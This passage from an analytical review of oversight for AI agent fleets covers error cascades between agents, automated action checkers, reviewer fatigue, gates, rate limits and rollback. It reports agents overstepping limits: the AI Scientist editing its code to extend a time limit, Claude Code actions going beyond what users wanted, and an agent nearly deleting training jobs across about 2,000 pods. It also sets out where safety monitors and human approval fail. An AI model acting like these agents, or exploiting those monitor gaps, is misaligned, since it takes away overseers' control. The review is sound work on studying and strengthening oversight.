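A claim can also change form as agents use it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) give the example of a researcher agent that reports Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst agent calculates from this figure that costs rose 8.3%. A writer agent attributes the rise to supply chain problems, and a reviewer agent with no access to the source documents approves the report as well reasoned. A verifier that sees only the final text would have to work back through the explanation and the calculation to find the original mistake.

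Singh and Pawar tested this chain on 140 questions about company accounts. They altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, most by 15% to 40%, and then looked for the errors at each stage in two ways. They asked GPT-4o to find suspicious claims without giving it any sources, and they used a program to compare the numbers with reference data.

| Output checked | GPT-4o without sources | Program with reference data | At least one of the two |
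|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline occurs before the review stage. Better models help at the first stage, where the best model tested found 87% of the errors. But without sources, even a very capable model can't detect an incorrect sum of money if it is plausible.

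Some of the decline may be harmless, because later agents can leave out a false figure, and a checker can't detect a figure that is no longer there. In another version of the chain with no checks, about 61% of the false figures were still in the final report. Such omissions may also partly explain a mixed result in *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), which, by Itkin's account, found that longer chains can score better on an explicit measure of hallucination while becoming less accurate.

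Singh and Pawar then placed a checking program at each of the three handoffs. They report the share of false figures that escaped each check:

- **Researcher to analyst:** 24.6%
- **Analyst to writer:** 48.3%
- **Writer to reviewer:** 89.3%

These rates probably exaggerate how hard the errors become to detect. They appear to cover all 346 false figures, including those that earlier checks had removed. Only 24.6% of the 346 were still in the writer's text, and the last check caught 10.7% of the 346, so it may have caught as many as four in ten of those that were left.

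Singh and Pawar multiply the three rates to predict that 10.6% of the errors will survive all the checks, but the measured share was 16.2%. They attribute the gap to changes in how agents write numbers, but the calculation also assumes that the checks catch errors independently. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so the later checks caught only about one in 16 of the errors that the first had missed. Repeating the same kind of check later in a chain adds little if every check misses the same errors.

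Checking at the handoffs still worked far better than checking once at the end, which left 58.4% of the errors in place, compared with 60.7% for no check. But the check at the end could only flag errors, not send the report back for correction, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. In about a third of the cases the handoff checks caught, the next agent removed the false figure without adding the correct one.

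This chain can't oscillate, because it runs only once and no correction returns to an earlier agent. The decline in detection still matters for teams with a loop. In Itkin's model, the verifier corrects an error with the same strength however old it is. If a verifier is instead less likely to find older errors, a longer delay also lowers the gain, which makes overshoot less likely but leaves more false claims in the team's work.

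## Whether to make review faster, gentler or earlier

Faster review shortens the delay, gentler review keeps the feedback loop stable under a longer delay, and earlier review checks actions before agents take them. Operators can also slow their agents down or make actions easier to undo. These remedies don't all address the same problem, and gentler review can ease one problem while making another worse.

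### Faster: automated checks

The quickest automated checks compare an action with a list of rules. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a mobile robot arm whose control software checked each requested action against permissions, forbidden zones and similar limits. The check took less than 0.72 microseconds in 99% of cases. On a real robot, passing messages between programs would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) reports rule decisions that take a few microseconds.

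Checks that have to interpret a written rule take longer. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, had agents in a supermarket supply chain read the company's rules before each important action, then go ahead, change their plan or ask a person. Each check added an average of 0.65 seconds, or about 1% of the time between actions for an agent that acts once a minute. At Cursor's peak of 1,000 commits a second, about 650 of these checks would be running at any moment, so the main burden would be computing power rather than delay.

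The agents decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs. In both errors, the agent found the right rules but reasoned to the wrong conclusion. In one of them, it failed to ask a person about a $45,000 order that needed approval. Because each agent in this design judges its own actions, anything that misleads the agent can also make its check fail.

In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a separate model checks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. In tests, the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

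In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Quick checks are weakest on questions like this, which depend on what someone meant.

A check before an action also can't catch what goes wrong during it. Qin and colleagues' software monitored actions in progress as well, but missed 38.7% of the violations that began after approval. This figure is weak evidence of how real monitors would perform, because the researchers chose the probability that the software would notice each violation.

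Faster checking can reduce oscillation, strengthen deterrence and limit exposure, but only if it replaces the slow step in the loop. If a company decides how strict to be from last week's report, checking each change in a second does not remove the week's delay. OpenAI widened its internal monitoring in autumn 2026 to cover every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

Removing one bottleneck can also overload the next. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. In the earlier queue example, the team can review 100 cases an hour and receives 80. A 25% increase would bring it 100 cases an hour, and its backlog would then grow without limit.

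### Gentler: weaker or more gradual correction

Itkin recommends gradual responses over abrupt ones but calls the choice a dilemma, because abrupt responses are decisive but fragile, while gradual ones are resilient but slow. An overseer can be gentler by punishing less or by responding less abruptly as violations rise, and these have different effects. The table applies Itkin's formulas to his main example, in which an agent gains 2 by breaking the rule.

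| Punishment | Sharpness | Share of rule-breakers at equilibrium | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 63% | 0.47 |
| 3.5 | 10 | 75% | 0.97 |
| 7 | 5 | 54% | 0.88 |
| 14 | 5 | 36% | 0.79 |

Halving the punishment roughly doubles the longest delay at which the loop is stable, but three quarters of the agents then break the rule. If the punishment fell below about 2.1, all the agents would break it, and the population would be stable in that state at any delay.

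Smaller punishments are also less likely to meet the deterrence condition, which requires a larger fine the later it arrives. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, halving a fine weakens deterrence as much as delaying it by another 6.6 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the equivalent delay is 69 rounds. An operator who reduces punishments to prevent oscillation may therefore make it worthwhile for agents to break the rules.

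The last row of the table suggests that an overseer can avoid this conflict by being gradual but not lenient. In this example, doubling the punishment while halving the sharpness cuts rule-breaking from 63% to 36% and still raises the critical delay from 0.47 to 0.79.

This combination has drawbacks. A gradual overseer punishes more often when violations are rare, so if it sometimes mistakes innocent acts for violations, it will punish more innocent agents, and each punishment will be twice as large. It also can't increase the penalty if it already removes all of an agent's permissions. Itkin's simulations support lower sharpness, but perhaps partly because a gradual overseer never completely stops enforcing. Punishing a fixed minimum share of violations, as described earlier, would provide that benefit without changing the sharpness.

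Gentler review can also increase exposure, which we can measure by adding up the error over the rounds in which agents break the rule too often. In the round-by-round example with a lag of five rounds and a gain of 0.25, the first such period lasts four rounds and the error adds up to 2.5 times the starting error. With a gain of 0.1, that period lasts 13 rounds and the total is 5.8 times the starting error.

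But the higher-gain loop keeps swinging back into excess before it settles, which brings its total to about 19. The gentler loop barely overshoots, so its total stays at about 6. Weak correction is therefore worse if a single early violation could be disastrous, but better if the harm comes from many small violations. Without a lag, this trade-off disappears. The total is then 1 divided by the gain, so the stronger correction is better (4 against 10).

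Corrections can also be too sparse to work. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) models a shared record with many entries, each of which is right or wrong. In an ordinary update, an agent reads three entries at random and copies the majority value into another entry. A check instead writes the correct value into one random entry. If most entries are wrong, later updates tend to overwrite the corrections.

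Suppose 875 of 1,000 entries are wrong and the operator can make 750 checks. If the operator makes them all at once, about 413 wrong entries remain. Correct entries are then in the majority, and ordinary updates tend to correct the rest. If the operator instead spreads the 750 checks evenly over 8,000 updates, more than 850 entries are still wrong at the end, according to Gupta's equations. In this model, steady checking reverses the wrong majority only if checks make up more than one ninth of all updates.

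Small teams need a larger margin. With 16 entries, 14 of them wrong, nine checks are enough on average to reach the tipping point, but a 95% chance of lasting recovery takes 23 because random checks often land on the same entry twice and a small record can slip back into error by chance. Checking each entry once would take only 16 checks, and an operator that can write the correct value to all the entries after a single lookup doesn't need this schedule.

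Gupta also compared different schedules in 108 runs with language models, but the results were too uncertain to show which schedule was best. Checking early is not always better in theory, either. In one of Gupta's examples, a single weak check removes more error after a round of majority copying than before it.

### Earlier: deciding which actions to stop

A pre-action gate can prevent a violation. It also helps deterrence, because an agent gains nothing from an action that never happens. But the fleet of 200 agents in the queue example takes 12,000 actions an hour. Sending them all to a human team that can review 100 cases would overwhelm it, so the operator has to choose which actions to hold for review.

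An agent that reads a customer database and then sends an email could be leaking data, even if each action is allowed on its own. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* therefore proposes "policies on paths". Each policy is a function that takes the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would break a rule. Software outside the agent calculates this probability before each step and can respond by asking a person for approval.

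The path may involve several agents. At a bank, an advisory agent might read confidential information about a deal and then give a task to a trading agent. Each agent has stayed within its own permissions, but together they may have crossed a barrier that the bank must maintain. The gate needs an up-to-date record of both agents to detect this. If the record takes a minute to update, the gate relies on a stale signal, even though it checks every action in advance. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments.

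*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues) offers a rule for teams of language models that debate a question before acting. After each round, software finds the most similar debates in a set where the correct answers are known. It uses the share of correct answers in those debates to calculate a lower bound on the chance that the team's current answer is correct. The team acts only if this bound exceeds a threshold the user chose.

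The bound is designed to be lower when there is less evidence. If 19 of 20 similar debates ended correctly, the simple estimate is 95%, but a standard 95% confidence lower bound is about 78%. With 190 correct out of 200, the bound rises to about 92%. A team with a 90% threshold would act only in the second case.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on six benchmarks. It let teams act without a person in up to 84% of cases, with accuracy of up to 96% when they did. On the hardest data sets, it passed questions to people instead of forcing a decision. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that debates the software treats as similar are about equally reliable, which might not hold for a new kind of task.

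If a fleet matched both of the best figures, only about 15 of its 95 cases an hour would reach the reviewers. In the queue example, the average time to a finished review would fall from 12 minutes to less than one. But about three wrong decisions an hour would go ahead without anyone looking at them.

### What repeated approvals do to reviewers

A gate protects a system only as well as its reviewer judges requests. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The company therefore tested reviewers with a clearly dangerous request.

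In one experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers took part in what appeared to be an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers rejected it in 13.6% of cases, while an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

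The people caught only six commands that the checker missed. In this test, asking people to approve every action as well as using the checker would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the checker alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting real data. The drop over time may partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests, because people who click through quickly see more of them. The experiment is strong evidence that people miss dangerous requests during routine approval, but weaker evidence of how fast any one person tires.

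Evidence from real use is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because repeated approvals wear reviewers out and handing work to agents erodes the skills they need to judge it. The position paper draws on research into automation and contains no new experiment. They still recommend gates for consequential actions, along with breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention.

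They also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole. Anthropic's data are consistent with this, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests. People may reject a plan because they want something else, though, so these rates don't measure safety. Reviewing finished work in larger units also lets the agent do more before anyone looks. Reviewing the plan in advance avoids this problem, as long as the agent sticks to the plan.

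Attention alone may not be enough. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. For example, a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi also co-wrote the position paper, so the two works are not independent.

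Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates how reviewer fatigue could change the best number of approvals. The simulation uses 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for a set number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, until reliability reaches 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
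|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending fewer actions works better because the reviewer is fresher for those that remain. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has fitted that curve to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue. In this model, five people who can each handle 25 reviews could check all 125 actions without a mistake. A company can therefore respond to fatigue by hiring more reviewers as well as by sending them fewer actions.

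Approval rates measure only part of how people oversee agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. These users may be replacing routine approvals with closer attention to important moments, although more interruptions don't necessarily mean that they catch more of the dangerous actions.

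### Slower agents and reversible actions

A rate limit reduces exposure because slower agents do less during the review delay and send reviewers fewer cases, which shortens the delay. In the queue example, 200 agents took 2,400 actions during an average 12-minute review. If each agent worked 10% more slowly, the number of cases would fall from 95 an hour to 85.5 and the average review would take about four minutes. The fleet would take about 745 actions in that time, a reduction of nearly 70%. If reviewers had started with 50 cases an hour, the same limit would have reduced exposure by about 18%.

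Slower agents may also be easier to deter. If an agent discounts future penalties with each action it takes, acting less often during the delay makes it discount the penalty less. The effect on oscillation depends on whether the limit also slows learning. Agents that act less often but still share notes instantly could change their behaviour almost as fast as before.

The limit reduces output, and it has to be outside the agent's control. Passi and Singh describe tests of the AI Scientist, a system built by Sakana AI to automate research. When its experiments ran over a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

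Staged release limits how many agents a new problem can affect. If a harmful instruction reaches only ten of the 200 agents at first, they take 120 actions during a 12-minute review instead of 2,400. But a rare fault would take longer to show up. If it appears once in 1,000 actions, 200 agents produce one case every five minutes on average, and ten agents produce one every 100 minutes. Gradual updates might also reduce overshoot, because the whole fleet doesn't change at once. Experiments on agent fleets would have to confirm these arguments, which are based on arithmetic.

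Undoing an action (rollback) after a late review reduces the harm and takes away what the violator gained. Claude Code's auto mode relies on rollback when it lets edits to files inside a project skip the automated checker, because users can review those edits through version control. The checker is then used mainly for actions that are harder to undo. In one case at Anthropic, the checker stopped an agent from shutting down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and deleting training jobs in progress.

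Undoing an action often fails outside a codebase. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, rollback succeeded only 53% of the time, partly because some actions had no reverse action. Even in a codebase, restoring a file doesn't undo work that other agents based on the changed version, or make a leaked password secret again.

Stop switches have a similar weakness: they help only if someone notices the problem and uses the switch before the harm occurs, which is unlikely when an agent can do the damage in seconds. The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to intervene and to override or reverse what the system does. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to agents meant to work largely independently of people. For fast or irreversible actions, a gate or a limit on permissions is safer than a stop switch or a rollback.

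Tallam lists several responses between allowing an action and refusing it. An overseer can pause the agent, ask a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the details of the action, postpone it until a condition is met, or roll it back. An operator could use these to match the response to the risk, for example by letting an agent prepare a payment but holding the transfer until the record of the agent's earlier steps is complete.

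### Matching remedies to problems

In the table, "experiment" means a test with people or language models, and "simulation" means a computer experiment with simpler agents or robots. "Theory" means the entry follows from a mathematical model, and "argument" means it rests on reasoning without a model or test of that effect.

| Remedy | Oscillation | Weak deterrence | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster automated checks | Help if they shorten the loop's delay (theory, simulation) | Help, since people cooperated more when responses came faster (experiment) | Help with violations that the checks can recognise (experiment) |
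| Smaller punishments | Help (theory) | Make it worse (theory) | More rule-breaking at equilibrium (theory) |
| More gradual enforcement | Helps (theory, simulation) | Helps or harms, depending on the size of the punishment (theory) | Slower first response, but possibly less harm in total (theory) |
| Approval before every action | Little effect if strictness depends on old figures (argument) | Helps by removing the gain from violations that reviewers catch (argument) | Limited by inattentive reviewers (experiment) |
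| Selective escalation | Little direct effect (argument) | Could weaken it if agents learn which actions escape review (argument) | Helps if reviewers tire (simulation with an assumed fatigue curve) |
| Rate limits | Help if they also slow learning (theory) | Help if agents discount by action (theory) | Help most when reviewers are near capacity (theory) |
| Staged release | May reduce overshoot (argument) | Little effect (argument) | Helps with faults that would affect the whole fleet (argument) |
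| Rollback | Little direct effect (argument) | Helps by removing the gain (argument) | Helps only with reversible actions (simulation) |
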